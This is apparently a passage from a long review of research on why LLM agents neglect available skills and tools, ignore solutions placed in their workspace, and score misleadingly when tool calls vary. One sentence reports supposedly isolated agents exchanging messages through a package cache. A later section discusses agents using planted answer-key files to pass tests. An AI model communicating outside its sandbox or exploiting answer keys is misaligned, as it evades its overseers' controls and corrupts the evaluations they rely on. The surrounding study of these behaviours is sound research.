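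The plans were also incomplete. In their first reply, agents told to plan named 39.9% of the relevant skills. The same models named 70.6% when they were given nearly the same text but asked only to choose skills. Liu and colleagues conclude that choosing skills and starting the task compete within a single reply. They suggest that each description acts like a small conditional instruction to open the skill if a certain situation comes up, and that a thousand of these are hard to follow while also solving a problem. This is their interpretation of the agents' behaviour, since they didn't examine the models' internal workings. The two prompts also asked for different outputs, and a model returning a list of names may include more borderline candidates than one writing a plan it must carry out.

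### Choosing skills before the task begins

If doing the task interferes with choosing, it should help to choose first and then show the agent only the chosen skills. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, each passing on at most five skills. In one, a model read the whole list. In another, a search system compared numerical representations of the task's meaning and each skill's meaning, with no language model making the choice. The third combined them: a model wrote several search queries, the system retrieved candidates, and the model picked from those. These are the results with 1,000 irrelevant skills, with the amount of text the models processed counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

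| Who chooses the skills | Relevant skills opened | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, during the task | 27.4% | 38.6% | 1,966,000 |
| A model, beforehand | 62.0% | 51.6% | 547,000 |
| Search only, beforehand | 58.6% | 46.5% | 503,000 |
| Search and a model, beforehand | 67.1% | 52.8% | 554,000 |

Choosing skills beforehand restored task success to about the level without irrelevant skills. It also used less than a third as much text, because the agent no longer reread a thousand descriptions at every step. With 10,000 irrelevant skills, where reading the whole list was impractical, the combined method still solved 50.4% of tasks.

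The method has drawbacks. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, choosing took a median of 19 seconds when a model read the whole list, and the combined method took 41 seconds. That delay might be acceptable before a fifteen-minute programming task but would be noticeable in a customer chat. A bad choice is also hard to undo, because the agent never sees the skills left out. The tasks had 2.52 relevant skills on average, but the agent received only 1.78 to 1.97 of them. With 10 irrelevant skills, the agent solved no more tasks when skills were chosen beforehand than when it chose them itself.

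These results show that the remedy works on long lists, but they give little evidence of which cause it removes. Choosing skills beforehand takes the decision away from the agent while it is busy, shortens the list, and removes the distracting descriptions. Agents still didn't open every relevant skill they were given.

### Why task success hid the failure

A developer who tracked only solved tasks might have missed the problem. With 100 irrelevant skills, GLM-5 opened 55.0% of the relevant skills instead of 79.6%, but the share of tasks it solved fell only from 57.3% to 56.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24 of its 37 tasks with no irrelevant skills and 23 with 1,000, even though it opened less than half as many relevant skills in the second case.

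Liu and colleagues explain that strong models can work around a skill they missed. An agent that never opens the skill on control loops may still know enough to write a control loop. Their scoring also made missed skills harder to notice, because a task counted as solved if any of three attempts passed. An agent that missed a crucial skill twice and found it the third time got full credit.

The fall also looks small because the agents could do many of the tasks without any skills. The three open-weight models solved an average of 29.2% of tasks with no skills and 51.6% with the relevant skills installed, a gain of about 22 points. Adding 1,000 irrelevant skills cut that gain to about 9 points, a loss of nearly 60%. The share of relevant skills opened fell by a similar proportion, 63%. With 100 irrelevant skills, agents opened 28% fewer relevant skills but lost only about a tenth of the gain,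 so in that case the workarounds did make up for most of the drop in skill use.

Leaving a skill unopened doesn't always make an agent's answers worse. *mimeo* (2026) describes skills compiled from the public work of well-known AI researchers. Agents opened them in only 5 of 16 runs, yet their answers scored as well as when the same text was in the prompt throughout. A description of a researcher's agenda isn't obviously relevant to a code review, so the agents may have been right to ignore it.

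### Do models know when they need a tool?

Even when the list is short, an agent may pass over a tool because it overestimates what it can do alone. In *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, Su, Long and colleagues (2026) tested whether models open skills when they need them. They assembled about 26,000 skills and 5,400 problems, including medical calculations, theorem questions and programming tasks. A keyword search picked 50 skills for each problem, and the model could open any of them after reading their names and descriptions.

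Models varied widely in how often they opened skills. Llama-3.1-8B opened one on 72.1% of problems, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B on 11.1%, and GPT-5.4 on 31.2%.

Su and colleagues tested whether models open skills more often when they need them. They compared problems that a model had solved without skills with problems it had failed without them, including only cases in which the search had found a relevant skill. Across eight models, the rate of opening a skill was 36.9% in both groups. GPT-5.4 came closest to opening skills according to need, doing so on 40.2% of the problems it had failed and 34.4% of those it had solved. Llama-3.1-8B opened skills less often on problems it had failed (69.4%) than on those it had solved (84.5%).

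GPT-5.4 was much better at judging relevance. It opened a skill on 36.6% of problems when the candidates included a relevant one, and on 3.6% when they didn't. So a model can recognize whether a skill fits the problem and still misjudge whether it needs the help.

Su and colleagues also tried requiring the model to pick one of the 50 candidate skills, so it no longer decided whether to use a skill, only which one. The harness then put the chosen skill's full text in the prompt.

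| Model | Problems on which it chose to open a skill | Solved with no skills | Solved when opening was optional | Solved when it had to pick one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.1% | 29.8% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.1% | 53.3% | 59.9% | 62.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 28.3% | 43.4% | 46.7% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.0% | 38.8% | 43.2% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 50.8% | 55.3% | 62.4% |
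| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.1% | 47.8% | 48.5% | 59.2% |

The four models that seldom opened skills gained between 7 and 11 points when they had to pick one, while the two that often opened them gained less than 3. Llama-3.3-70B could evidently pick useful skills and benefit from them, but it gained almost nothing from having them available when it didn't have to pick one.

### Reading the need for a tool from inside the model

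In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model's *hidden states* just before a reply already contain information about whether the model needs a tool. Hidden states are long lists of numbers that represent the text the model has read, and the model computes its next word from them.

They first made each model answer a set of tasks with no tools. They labelled a task "tool needed" if the model got it wrong and "not needed" if it got it right. Then they gave the model each task and recorded its hidden states at the last piece of the prompt, before it had written anything. Finally, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that turns those numbers into a probability:

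P(tool needed) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here h is the list of hidden-state values, w contains a weight for each value, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Sun and colleagues trained the probe on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others.

Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time across six models. Guessing would give 50%. The tasks ranged from trivial sums to trillion-scale arithmetic and questions about invented events. The probe still scored 83% to 96% among tasks of the same difficulty level, which suggests it wasn't just detecting hard questions.

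To act on the probe's prediction, Sun and colleagues wrote the first sentence of the model's reply themselves, stating either that it needed a tool or that it could manage without one, then let the model continue. Averaged over the six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. Telling models to use tools sparingly cut a similar number of calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, because the models also stopped making calls they needed.

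The savings came from removing unnecessary calls, because these models overused tools by default, so the study is indirect evidence about neglected tools. It does include one case of neglect. When told to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, the two Llama models often wrote that they intended to call one and then never made a valid call. Accuracy for the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 83.1% to 47.9%, although the probe could still detect from its hidden states when a tool was needed.

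In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence of neglect in four small models. They gave the models arithmetic problems and a calculator, and counted a problem as needing the calculator if the model got it wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. Both Llama models left the calculator unused on about three-quarters of the problems that needed it. Qwen3-8B left it unused on only about a quarter, but called it on 45% of the problems it could reliably solve alone. When given factual questions and a search tool, all four models skipped more than half of the searches they needed.

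Cheng and colleagues also trained probes and used them to control when the models called tools. If the probe predicted that the model needed a tool, they forced it to begin a tool call, and otherwise they blocked the call. On new arithmetic problems, the share of decisions that didn't match the model's need fell from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B. The improvement was smaller on factual questions. These figures cover only the decision whether to call a tool, and a model can still give a wrong answer after deciding correctly.

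The experiments show that the models' hidden states contain information about whether a tool is needed, and that a probe trained on hundreds of labelled examples can extract it. Both studies go further and describe the models as knowing that they need a tool and failing to act on it. But the models never received those labels, so they may not have learned to use the information when deciding whether to call a tool. Still, forcing the call at the right moments fixed many of the errors, so the decision to call is a real weak point.

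That decision also seems partly separate from the choice of tool. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), researchers added a fixed pattern of numbers to the models' hidden states as they ran. Strengthening this pattern made the models call tools more often, up to 82% of the time for Qwen3-4B, and they mostly still picked the right tool. An agent that never refunds anyone may therefore connect cracked kettles with `issue_refund` but have too little tendency to call tools at all.

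### Habits from training

A model's tendency to call tools comes partly from its training. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed in *PRIOR* how much training can change it. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B one tool for zooming into images and another for running code, then trained three copies of the model on different sets of worked examples. The examples that used tools made one call each in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. All three copies then went through the same *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. The only reward was for a correct final answer.

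The copy trained on single calls used tools on 75% of test questions, the second copy on 21%, and the copy trained on the most calls on 5%. With tools available, all three had an accuracy between 66% and 68%.

Hu and colleagues explain this with an idealised equation for the share of runs, I, in which the model uses a tool:

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D).

C is the model's accuracy when it uses a tool, D is its accuracy when it doesn't, and t is training time. The share rises when C is larger than D and falls when C is smaller. Before reinforcement learning, the copy trained on many calls got 43.5% of questions right with tools available and 63.5% without them, so training on correct answers taught it not to use the tools. Its worked examples also contained much less reasoning before each call, which Hu and colleagues suspect is why it used the tools so poorly.

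This model's habit of avoiding tools was reasonable, because it did better without them. The habit would become a problem if an operator later gave the model a tool it could use well. The equation describes training, and nothing in it corrects the habit afterward.

Other training experiments show that the effect can go either way. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one tool call per question, while a model first rewarded for using tools kept making three to five after those rewards stopped. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers made models call tools more and more, beyond what the problems required. These experiments show that training changes how often models call tools, but a developer can't predict the direction just from knowing that the reward was for correct answers.

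Training can also lead a model to call tools it no longer has. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a model with only a shell kept trying to call specialised tools familiar from its training. On one set of command-line tasks, 66% of its runs ended after such calls. The shell could have done the work, but the model didn't write the equivalent shell commands.

Habits may also explain some of the large differences between commercial models, though the evidence is weaker. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), agents checked blockchain programs for security flaws with 83 skills available. In OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened them in none. Moving DeepSeek-V4-Pro to other harnesses made almost no difference. The study attributes the gap to the models' capability, in particular their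 ability to follow instructions. But OpenAI makes both GPT-5.5 and Codex, so training on similar set-ups could explain the gap equally well. The capability explanation also fits poorly with the tests by Su and colleagues, in which the larger Llama model opened far fewer skills than the smaller one. Two commercial models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate one cause.

### Which causes matter for a short list of tools

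A crowded tool list probably isn't what stops the shop's agent from issuing refunds. A support agent might have a dozen tools, and adding 10 irrelevant skills lowered the share of relevant ones that agents opened by only about 5 points. Even with no irrelevant skills on the list to distract them, agents left more than a quarter of the relevant skills unopened, and in about one run in eleven they opened none.

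The remaining causes are some mixture of the pull of the task itself, poor judgement of when a tool is needed, and habits from training. The best evidence on judgement comes from the experiments that forced calls at the right moments, but they used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, on arithmetic and factual questions that a model can try to answer without a tool. An agent should find it easier to recognise that it needs a refund tool. But if its training mostly rewarded polite and complete replies, it may have learned that opening a ticket is good enough.

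## Do agents find and use tools nobody told them about?

The shop's agent could run the undocumented refund program through its shell, but it has to find the program first and then decide to run it. Agents can fail at either step. In the most direct experiments so far, they often saw something that would have finished their task but didn't use it.

### Hidden affordances

The refund program offers what design researchers call an *affordance*, an action that an object makes possible for a particular user, as a door handle makes pulling possible for someone with a hand. In *Technology Affordances*, Gaver (1991) separated affordances from the information people have about them. A *perceptible* affordance comes with signs of what the user can do. A *hidden* affordance has no such signs, so people have to infer it from other evidence. With a *false* affordance, the signs suggest an action that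 isn't possible, as a handle does on a locked door.

A refund tool declared to the shop's agent is a perceptible affordance, and the unmentioned program is a hidden one. If the shop removes a tool but still mentions it in the system prompt, the prompt creates a false affordance.

Gaver also described how acting on one affordance can reveal another. A pivoting door handle looks graspable, but its appearance doesn't show that it turns. Someone who grasps it and presses down feels it move, and can then pull to find out whether the door opens. Similarly, an agent using a shell can list the files in a folder, notice a file name that looks worth opening, and open the file, which may explain how to issue refunds. An agent that doesn't list the files won't find that explanation.

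### How much exploring is enough

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, worked out when a decision-maker can learn to behave well without knowing all its options. They built on the *Markov decision process* (MDP), a standard model of decisions made one after another. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another state, and a reward for each step. In the usual version, the decision-maker knows which actions it can take, though it may have to learn what they do.

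In the extended version, the decision-maker knows only some of its actions and can take only those, plus a special action called *explore*. Exploring leaves the state unchanged but reveals a new action with probability D(j, t), where j is the number of actions still to find and t is the number of attempts made in that state since the last discovery.

This chance can change as the search goes on. A person feeling for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it after each failed attempt, because less of the surface is left to check. Someone looking for a mathematical proof may become less hopeful with each failure, because a proof may not exist. If the attempts are random and the space is fixed, the chance stays the same.

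If each attempt has a constant chance p of finding a tool, the chance of finding it within k attempts is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05, an agent has about a 50% chance of finding the tool after 14 attempts and a 90% chance after 45. If it never explores, k is zero and it has no chance of finding the tool, however useful the tool might be.

When the chance of discovering an action falls with each attempt, persistence may not be enough. Halpern and colleagues give an example with one undiscovered action, where the chance of finding it on attempt t, written D(1, t), is 1/(t + 1)². The first three attempts then have chances of 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The probability of having found nothing after t attempts is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which always stays above one half, so a decision-maker is more likely than not to miss the action however many attempts it makes. If the chance falls more slowly,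 as 1/(t + 1), the probability of having found nothing is also 1/(t + 1), and 99 attempts give a 99% chance of success.

The result depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) and so on. If the sum grows without limit, the decision-maker can learn to do almost as well as if it had known every action from the start. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee that result when the missing action is better than the known ones, even if the decision-maker knows how many actions are missing and how large the reward would be. When the sum does grow without limit, the learning time depends on how fast it grows. If it grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, the learning time is polynomial, which is often manageable. If it grows only like the logarithm of that logarithm, the time is exponential.

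The decision-maker also needs to know when to stop, since it may already have found everything. Halpern and colleagues' algorithm keeps exploring a state until the running sum reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is an upper bound on the number of states and δ is the acceptable overall risk of failure. With a single state, a constant 5% chance per attempt and δ = 0.1, that takes 74 attempts.

Few support agents could reasonably make 74 attempts per customer. In the theory, success is the average reward over an unlimited future, so the effort of exploring eventually becomes negligible. An agent that starts afresh with each customer has to repeat that effort every time. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the machine holds an unlisted refund program, and a 5% chance of finding it on the first attempt if it exists. The first attempt then has a one in a thousand chance of success, so it is worth making only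 if finding the program is worth more than the effort of a thousand attempts. An agent that sticks to its listed tools may therefore be acting sensibly, provided that operators usually list the useful ones.

The theory also assumes that a decision-maker knows it may be missing something, and that once it discovers an action, it takes that action into account from then on. Language-model agents often fail to keep taking the actions they discover into account.

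### Solutions left in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks and measured whether agents used what they found. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, they put a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. On AppWorld, a set of everyday chores such as sending messages through simulated apps, they added a command to the agent's help text, with the description that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

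A solution counted as discovered if it appeared in the output of any command the agent ran, and as used if the agent ran a command that referred to it, even just to read the file. Each agent attempted every task ten times. The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning trained on terminal tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Runs in which the solution appeared | Runs in which the agent used it |
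|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% |

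Both columns show percentages of all runs. Among only the Terminal-Bench runs where the solution appeared, gpt-oss-120b used it 46% of the time and the other two models used it about 63% of the time. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore discovered solutions in most runs. This is true for every model on the other two benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench it is true only for gpt-oss-120b.

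Adding the solution raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 44.5% to 55.9%. The gains were only 2.6 percentage points on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench Verified, where the model rarely used the solution. But when the prompt told it to find and run `solution.sh`, it did so in 95% of Terminal-Bench runs and solved 81.7% of the tasks.

The high discovery rates don't show that agents look for hidden tools. The AppWorld prompt instructed the agent to run the help command that displayed the solution. On the other two benchmarks, the prompt's example of how to use the shell was a command that lists files.

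### What made agents use the solutions more often

Instructions helped, though less than one might expect. Engländer and colleagues tried several prompts with gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench:

| Prompt | Runs in which the agent used the solution | Original tasks solved, with no solution added |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 23.1% | 40.0% |
| With an instruction to explore first | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| With an added instruction to be curious | 30.1% | 42.4% |
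| With an instruction to explore and investigate every file found | 37.1% | 44.5% |

The main Terminal-Bench results, including the 37% figure, come from the last of these prompts, which told the agent to investigate every file it discovered. Part of the gap is therefore an ordinary failure to follow instructions. When the prompt didn't say this, the figure was 23%.

A well-timed reminder worked better. When the harness detected that the solution had appeared, it prompted the agent to consider whether anything it had seen might be relevant, and the agent then used the solution in 53% of runs. But this kind of reminder depends on knowing that there is something worth noticing, and an operator who has forgotten about a refund program wouldn't know that.

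More reasoning also made the agent more likely to use the solution on two of the benchmarks. When gpt-oss-120b went from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, the share of runs in which it used the solution rose from 11% to 37% on Terminal-Bench and from under 1% to 17% on SWE-Bench Verified. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every setting.

Giving the agent another tool had the opposite effect. When Engländer and colleagues added a file editor to agents that had only a shell, gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution on SWE-Bench Verified fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in one harness and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. They suspect that an agent with an editor goes straight to editing the code, while an agent with only a shell has to look around more.

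That isn't a good reason to remove the editor. In the second harness, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.8% of the original tasks with it and 5.8% without it. Engländer and colleagues write that the configurations with the most curious agents also perform best on the original benchmarks, which fits their prompts but clearly not the editor.

They also trained versions of Command A on different tasks. The version trained on a broad mix of terminal tasks used the AppWorld solution at least once in ten attempts on 41.5% of tasks. A version trained on AppWorld's own training tasks did so on 26.9%, although it solved more tasks at the first attempt. Factors other than breadth also matter, because training on software issues made an agent more likely to use the solutions on SWE-Bench Verified.

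All these versions learned from the shortest successful runs that gpt-oss-120b produced for each task, which may have taught them to avoid detours. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) similarly attributes agents' poor knowledge of their environments mainly to weak incentives to explore, since developers usually optimise agents to finish tasks in few steps. Changing this through training may be difficult. Engländer and colleagues tried three training methods meant to make agents respond to unexpected findings, and none increased the use of solutions.

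Agents used the solution even less often when it took extra work. When the solution was encrypted and a second file explained how to decrypt it, gpt-oss-120b used it in 20% of Terminal-Bench runs. The refund program could present a similar obstacle, because the agent would also have to find the file with the program's key.

### Were the agents trying not to cheat?

A file called `solution.sh` looks like an answer key left behind by mistake, so a model trained not to exploit flaws in its tests might leave it alone on purpose. That would be good behaviour, but an operator could learn little from it about whether the same model would run a legitimate refund program.

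Engländer and colleagues also checked whether the agents ignored the solution because they suspected a trap. They had GLM-4.7 read the three turns after each discovery in the runs where the agent ignored the solution, and it found no sign of this suspicion on any benchmark. For gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, the agent never mentioned the solution in its reasoning in 50% of these runs, mentioned it and moved on in 45%, and stated a preference for its own approach in 5%.

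But the classification had no category for agents that thought using the solution would be cheating. Such runs could have been classified as mentioning the solution and moving on, or as preferring another approach. A model could also have learned to avoid answer keys without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Engländer and colleagues got better evidence on Terminal-Bench by putting the solution in a file called `README.md`, the usual name for a project's introduction. The agent opened it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as it used `solution.sh`. Reading a README isn't dishonest, so a reluctance to cheat probably wasn't the main reason the agent ignored the solution there.

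AppWorld had no equivalent test. Agents could see that its solution command gave away the answer, and they used it least of all, so it remains plausible that they were avoiding cheating. Or they may pick from the help text only what seems to match the task. In one run where gpt-oss-120b had to send a phone message, it listed the available apps, including `solution`, and went straight to the phone app. Agents also passed over relevant skills when they had to choose from a list.

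Engländer and colleagues say the agents lacked *environmental curiosity*, the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) would reserve the word "curiosity" only for systems that predict how their environment will respond, choose actions partly to improve those predictions, and retain what they learn. One test they suggest is whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions that are about equally useful for its task.

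By that standard, the solution experiments measure only whether an agent follows up on information already in its context. An agent that opened every file in its folder and looked nowhere else would score very well, but it wouldn't find the refund program if that were in another folder.

### Undocumented tools that agents are meant to use

Programming tasks can test this without the problem of cheating. Large code libraries contain many internal functions missing from their public documentation, and a good programmer uses them instead of writing the same code again. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 series of five related tasks in Python libraries. The tasks described what the new code should do but never named the library functions that would help.

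They tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3, in two harnesses. Depending on the model and harness, agents read between 35% and 61% of the relevant library functions and used between 49% and 76% of them. The second range is higher because an agent can use a function without reading its code, for example by copying a call from elsewhere. The agents therefore found and used many functions that nobody had told them about. But the share of relevant functions they read fell from 76–91% in the first task of a series to 16–51% by the fifth.

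Agents could also reuse functions they had written in earlier tasks, which the prompt listed. They read nearly all of these and used 67% to 86%, so here too agents sometimes saw something useful and didn't use it. The scoring probably overstates somewhat how often this happened, because it counts the functions that one reference solution used, and another good solution might not need them all.

Ma and colleagues then varied the list for one model, Qwen3.7-plus:

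| What the prompt contained about the agent's earlier functions | Earlier functions reused | Library functions reused | Files opened per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.0% | 58.9% | 27.7 |
| A list of what they do, with encouragement to reuse them | 67.8% | 50.5% | 13.5 |

The list more than doubled reuse of the functions on it. Giving the agent the full source code instead, without encouragement, left reuse at 29.2%. The encouragement may therefore have mattered as much as the list.

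With the list, though, the agent opened half as many files and used fewer of the library functions, which the list didn't cover. It passed about 72% of the tests with or without the list, so you couldn't see this change from the pass rate. An operator who carefully describes some tools may make an agent less likely to find the others. If the shop adds a detailed guide to its ticket and delivery tools, the agent may have even less reason to look for the refund program. This result comes from one model in one harness, so the size of the effect could be different elsewhere.

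Agents search much harder when they can't do the task any other way. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Toh, Majumder and colleagues gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names such as `fn_efc8` and no descriptions, so the agents had to work out what each tool did by trying it. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed all 20 of their five-task sequences. They averaged 81 to 116 actions per sequence, compared with about 25 when the tools had ordinary names.

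Other models did far worse. GPT-5.4 completed 2 of the 20 sequences and ended every failed attempt before using up its allowed actions. gpt-oss-120b completed 85% of the sequences with ordinary names and none of those with scrambled names. Most of the detailed results on ignored solutions also come from gpt-oss-120b, so they may be a poor guide to what the best current models would do.

This ability is useful in practice. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), another benchmark for learning tools through use, describes inadequate documentation as a widespread problem in deployed systems. But the agents in Toh and colleagues' tests knew that the tools existed and that they needed them. The shop's agent doesn't know that it has a refund program or that it needs one, and it can always open a ticket instead.

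### A shared folder and newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the solution experiments on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest test is *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), by Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, which used models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Argon 4. Five copies of a model separately tried to predict the outputs of hidden mathematical functions from a limited number of observations. They could all do better by pooling their observations.

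In one version, the agents all had access to a shared folder with a meaningless name. It contained a note from a fictitious agent asking others to share their data. The prompt told agents to explore their workspace but didn't mention the folder, the note or other agents. Frontier agents communicated through the folder anyway.

In another version, the prompt mentioned a message board and the two tools for reading and posting, but didn't tell agents to use them. GPT-6 Astra agents posted about 35 messages per run and Argon 4 agents about 29. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 posted none. With the board, Argon 4's average score rose from 0.63 to 0.94 out of 1. Models that scored higher without the board tended to post more, but models of similar ability differed widely. Argon 4 posted about six times as many messages as Fable 5.1, which scored only slightly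 lower without the board.

These results suggest that some of the newest models follow up on things their instructions leave out. Agents have also done so without an invitation, as in July 2026, when supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI used a package cache to exchange messages. The shared folder was easier to find and use than the refund program, because the agents had instructions to explore and the note explained what to do with the folder. An agent that found the refund program would have to work out what the program was for and whether running it was allowed.

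## How does an unused tool distort a measurement of capability?

When an agent may call a tool but doesn't have to, its score on a test averages two kinds of run, those with a call and those without. Let c be the call rate, a₁ the accuracy in runs with a call, and a₀ the accuracy in runs without one. Then

accuracy = c·a₁ + (1 − c)·a₀ = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀).

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses this identity to work out how much of a change in a model's score is associated with a change in how often it calls its tools.

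Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 95% of questions correctly when it uses a calculator and 45% when it doesn't. If it uses the calculator on 90% of the questions, it scores 90%. If it uses the calculator on only 30%, it scores 60%. A tester who sees only the 60% may think the model is mediocre, although it gets almost everything right with the tool. The shop's refund agent never succeeds without its tool (a₀ = 0), so its score is proportional to its call rate.

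Comparisons between models suffer too. Say that two models both have these accuracies, and that the tester words the questions in two different ways:

| | Model A calls | Model A scores | Model B calls | Model B scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 90% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Second wording | 50% | 70% | 70% | 80% |

Model A leads by 10 points under the first wording and trails by 10 under the second, although neither model's skill at arithmetic or at using a calculator has changed.

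### Why a₁ − a₀ isn't the effect of a call

The identity holds for any set of results. But a₁ and a₀ come from different questions, and the model determined which questions went into each group, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect a call would have had.

Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Without the tool, the model gets 90% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones right. With the tool, it gets 90% of both right. If it calls the tool only on the hard questions, a₁ and a₀ are both 90%, so the tool looks useless even though it has raised the model's overall score from 55% to 90%. If the model calls the tool only on the easy questions, a₁ is 90% and a₀ is 20%, so the tool looks very helpful even though the overall score is still 55%.

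If a model's tool calls didn't depend on how hard the question was, a₁ − a₀ would be close to the true average effect. The eight models that Su and colleagues tested came close to this on average, since they opened skills equally often on problems they could already solve and problems they couldn't. But a tester can't assume that a new model will do the same. To measure the effect, the tester has to make the model answer the same questions both with and without calling the tool, or give it the tool's result.

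### Five wordings that never mention the tools

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave six open models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, questions about molecules, graphs, written music, financial tables and mathematics. They worded each question in five ways, with small differences such as whether it came before or after the data. A fixed description of the tools and how to call them came before the question, but the rest of the prompt didn't mention tools in any of the five wordings.

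Researchers asked Qwen3-8B, in five different wordings, how many atoms other than hydrogen are in a small bromine compound. The model had a tool that counts them. With four of the wordings, it called the tool and answered correctly. With the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it started counting in prose, ran out of its allotted text without calling the tool, and got the answer wrong. When the researchers included the tool's report in the prompt, the model answered correctly with all five wordings.

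These are the average scores on all 504 molecule questions:

| Model | Reasoning, no tools | Tools available | Tool's report already in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 92% | 99% |
| Phi-4 | 57% | 75% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 94% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 54% | 98% | 98% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55% | 100% | 100% |

Phi-4 appears to be by far the weakest model with tools, 25 points behind Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it is only 2 points behind when given the report. It called a tool in only half of its runs, and models that called one on these questions were right at least 97% of the time. The identity then implies that Phi-4 was right in about half of its other runs, roughly the same as with no tools, so almost all of its deficit came from not calling tools.

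To measure how stable a comparison was, the researchers took the difference in accuracy between two models under each wording and subtracted the smallest difference from the largest. They call this the pair's *wording spread*. In the invented example above, it would be 20 points. For molecules, the median spread was 17 points when the models could call tools and 2 points when they had the report. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that tools would halve the spread.

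With tools, the wording of the instructions changed which model led in 4 of the 15 pairs in molecules and 4 in music, with each model ahead by more than 5 points under some wording. No pair switched this way without tools. The effect was small for a tester who only wanted to pick a good model, though. Choosing the winner under one wording and using it under the other four lowered accuracy by 3 points in music and by less than 1 point elsewhere.

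### What changed the call rate

An ordinary formatting instruction greatly reduced how often some models called tools. All five wordings ended by telling the model how to give its answer, and "Respond with only the option letter" tended to lower call rates most. Qwen2.5-72B, an older and larger model, called tools in at most 3% of runs under that wording and at least 61% under the others. When the researchers replaced these endings with one neutral sentence, it called a tool every time. People who write such a line don't mean to forbid tools, and the model's size didn't prevent the drop. In the newer Qwen3 family, by contrast, models with at least 14 billion parameters called tools under almost every wording.

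The description of the tools mattered as well. The researchers tried three on the molecule questions, and in a separate test they rejected a model's first answer if it hadn't made a call. The table shows the average call rate, with the gap between the highest and lowest wording in brackets:

| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 84% (43 points) | 50% (27) | 89% (22) |
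| Second description | 97% (7) | 94% (6) | 100% (0) |
| Third description | 88% (34) | 64% (30) | 98% (11) |
| Original, with one rejection | 99% (1) | 77% (14) | 91% (21) |

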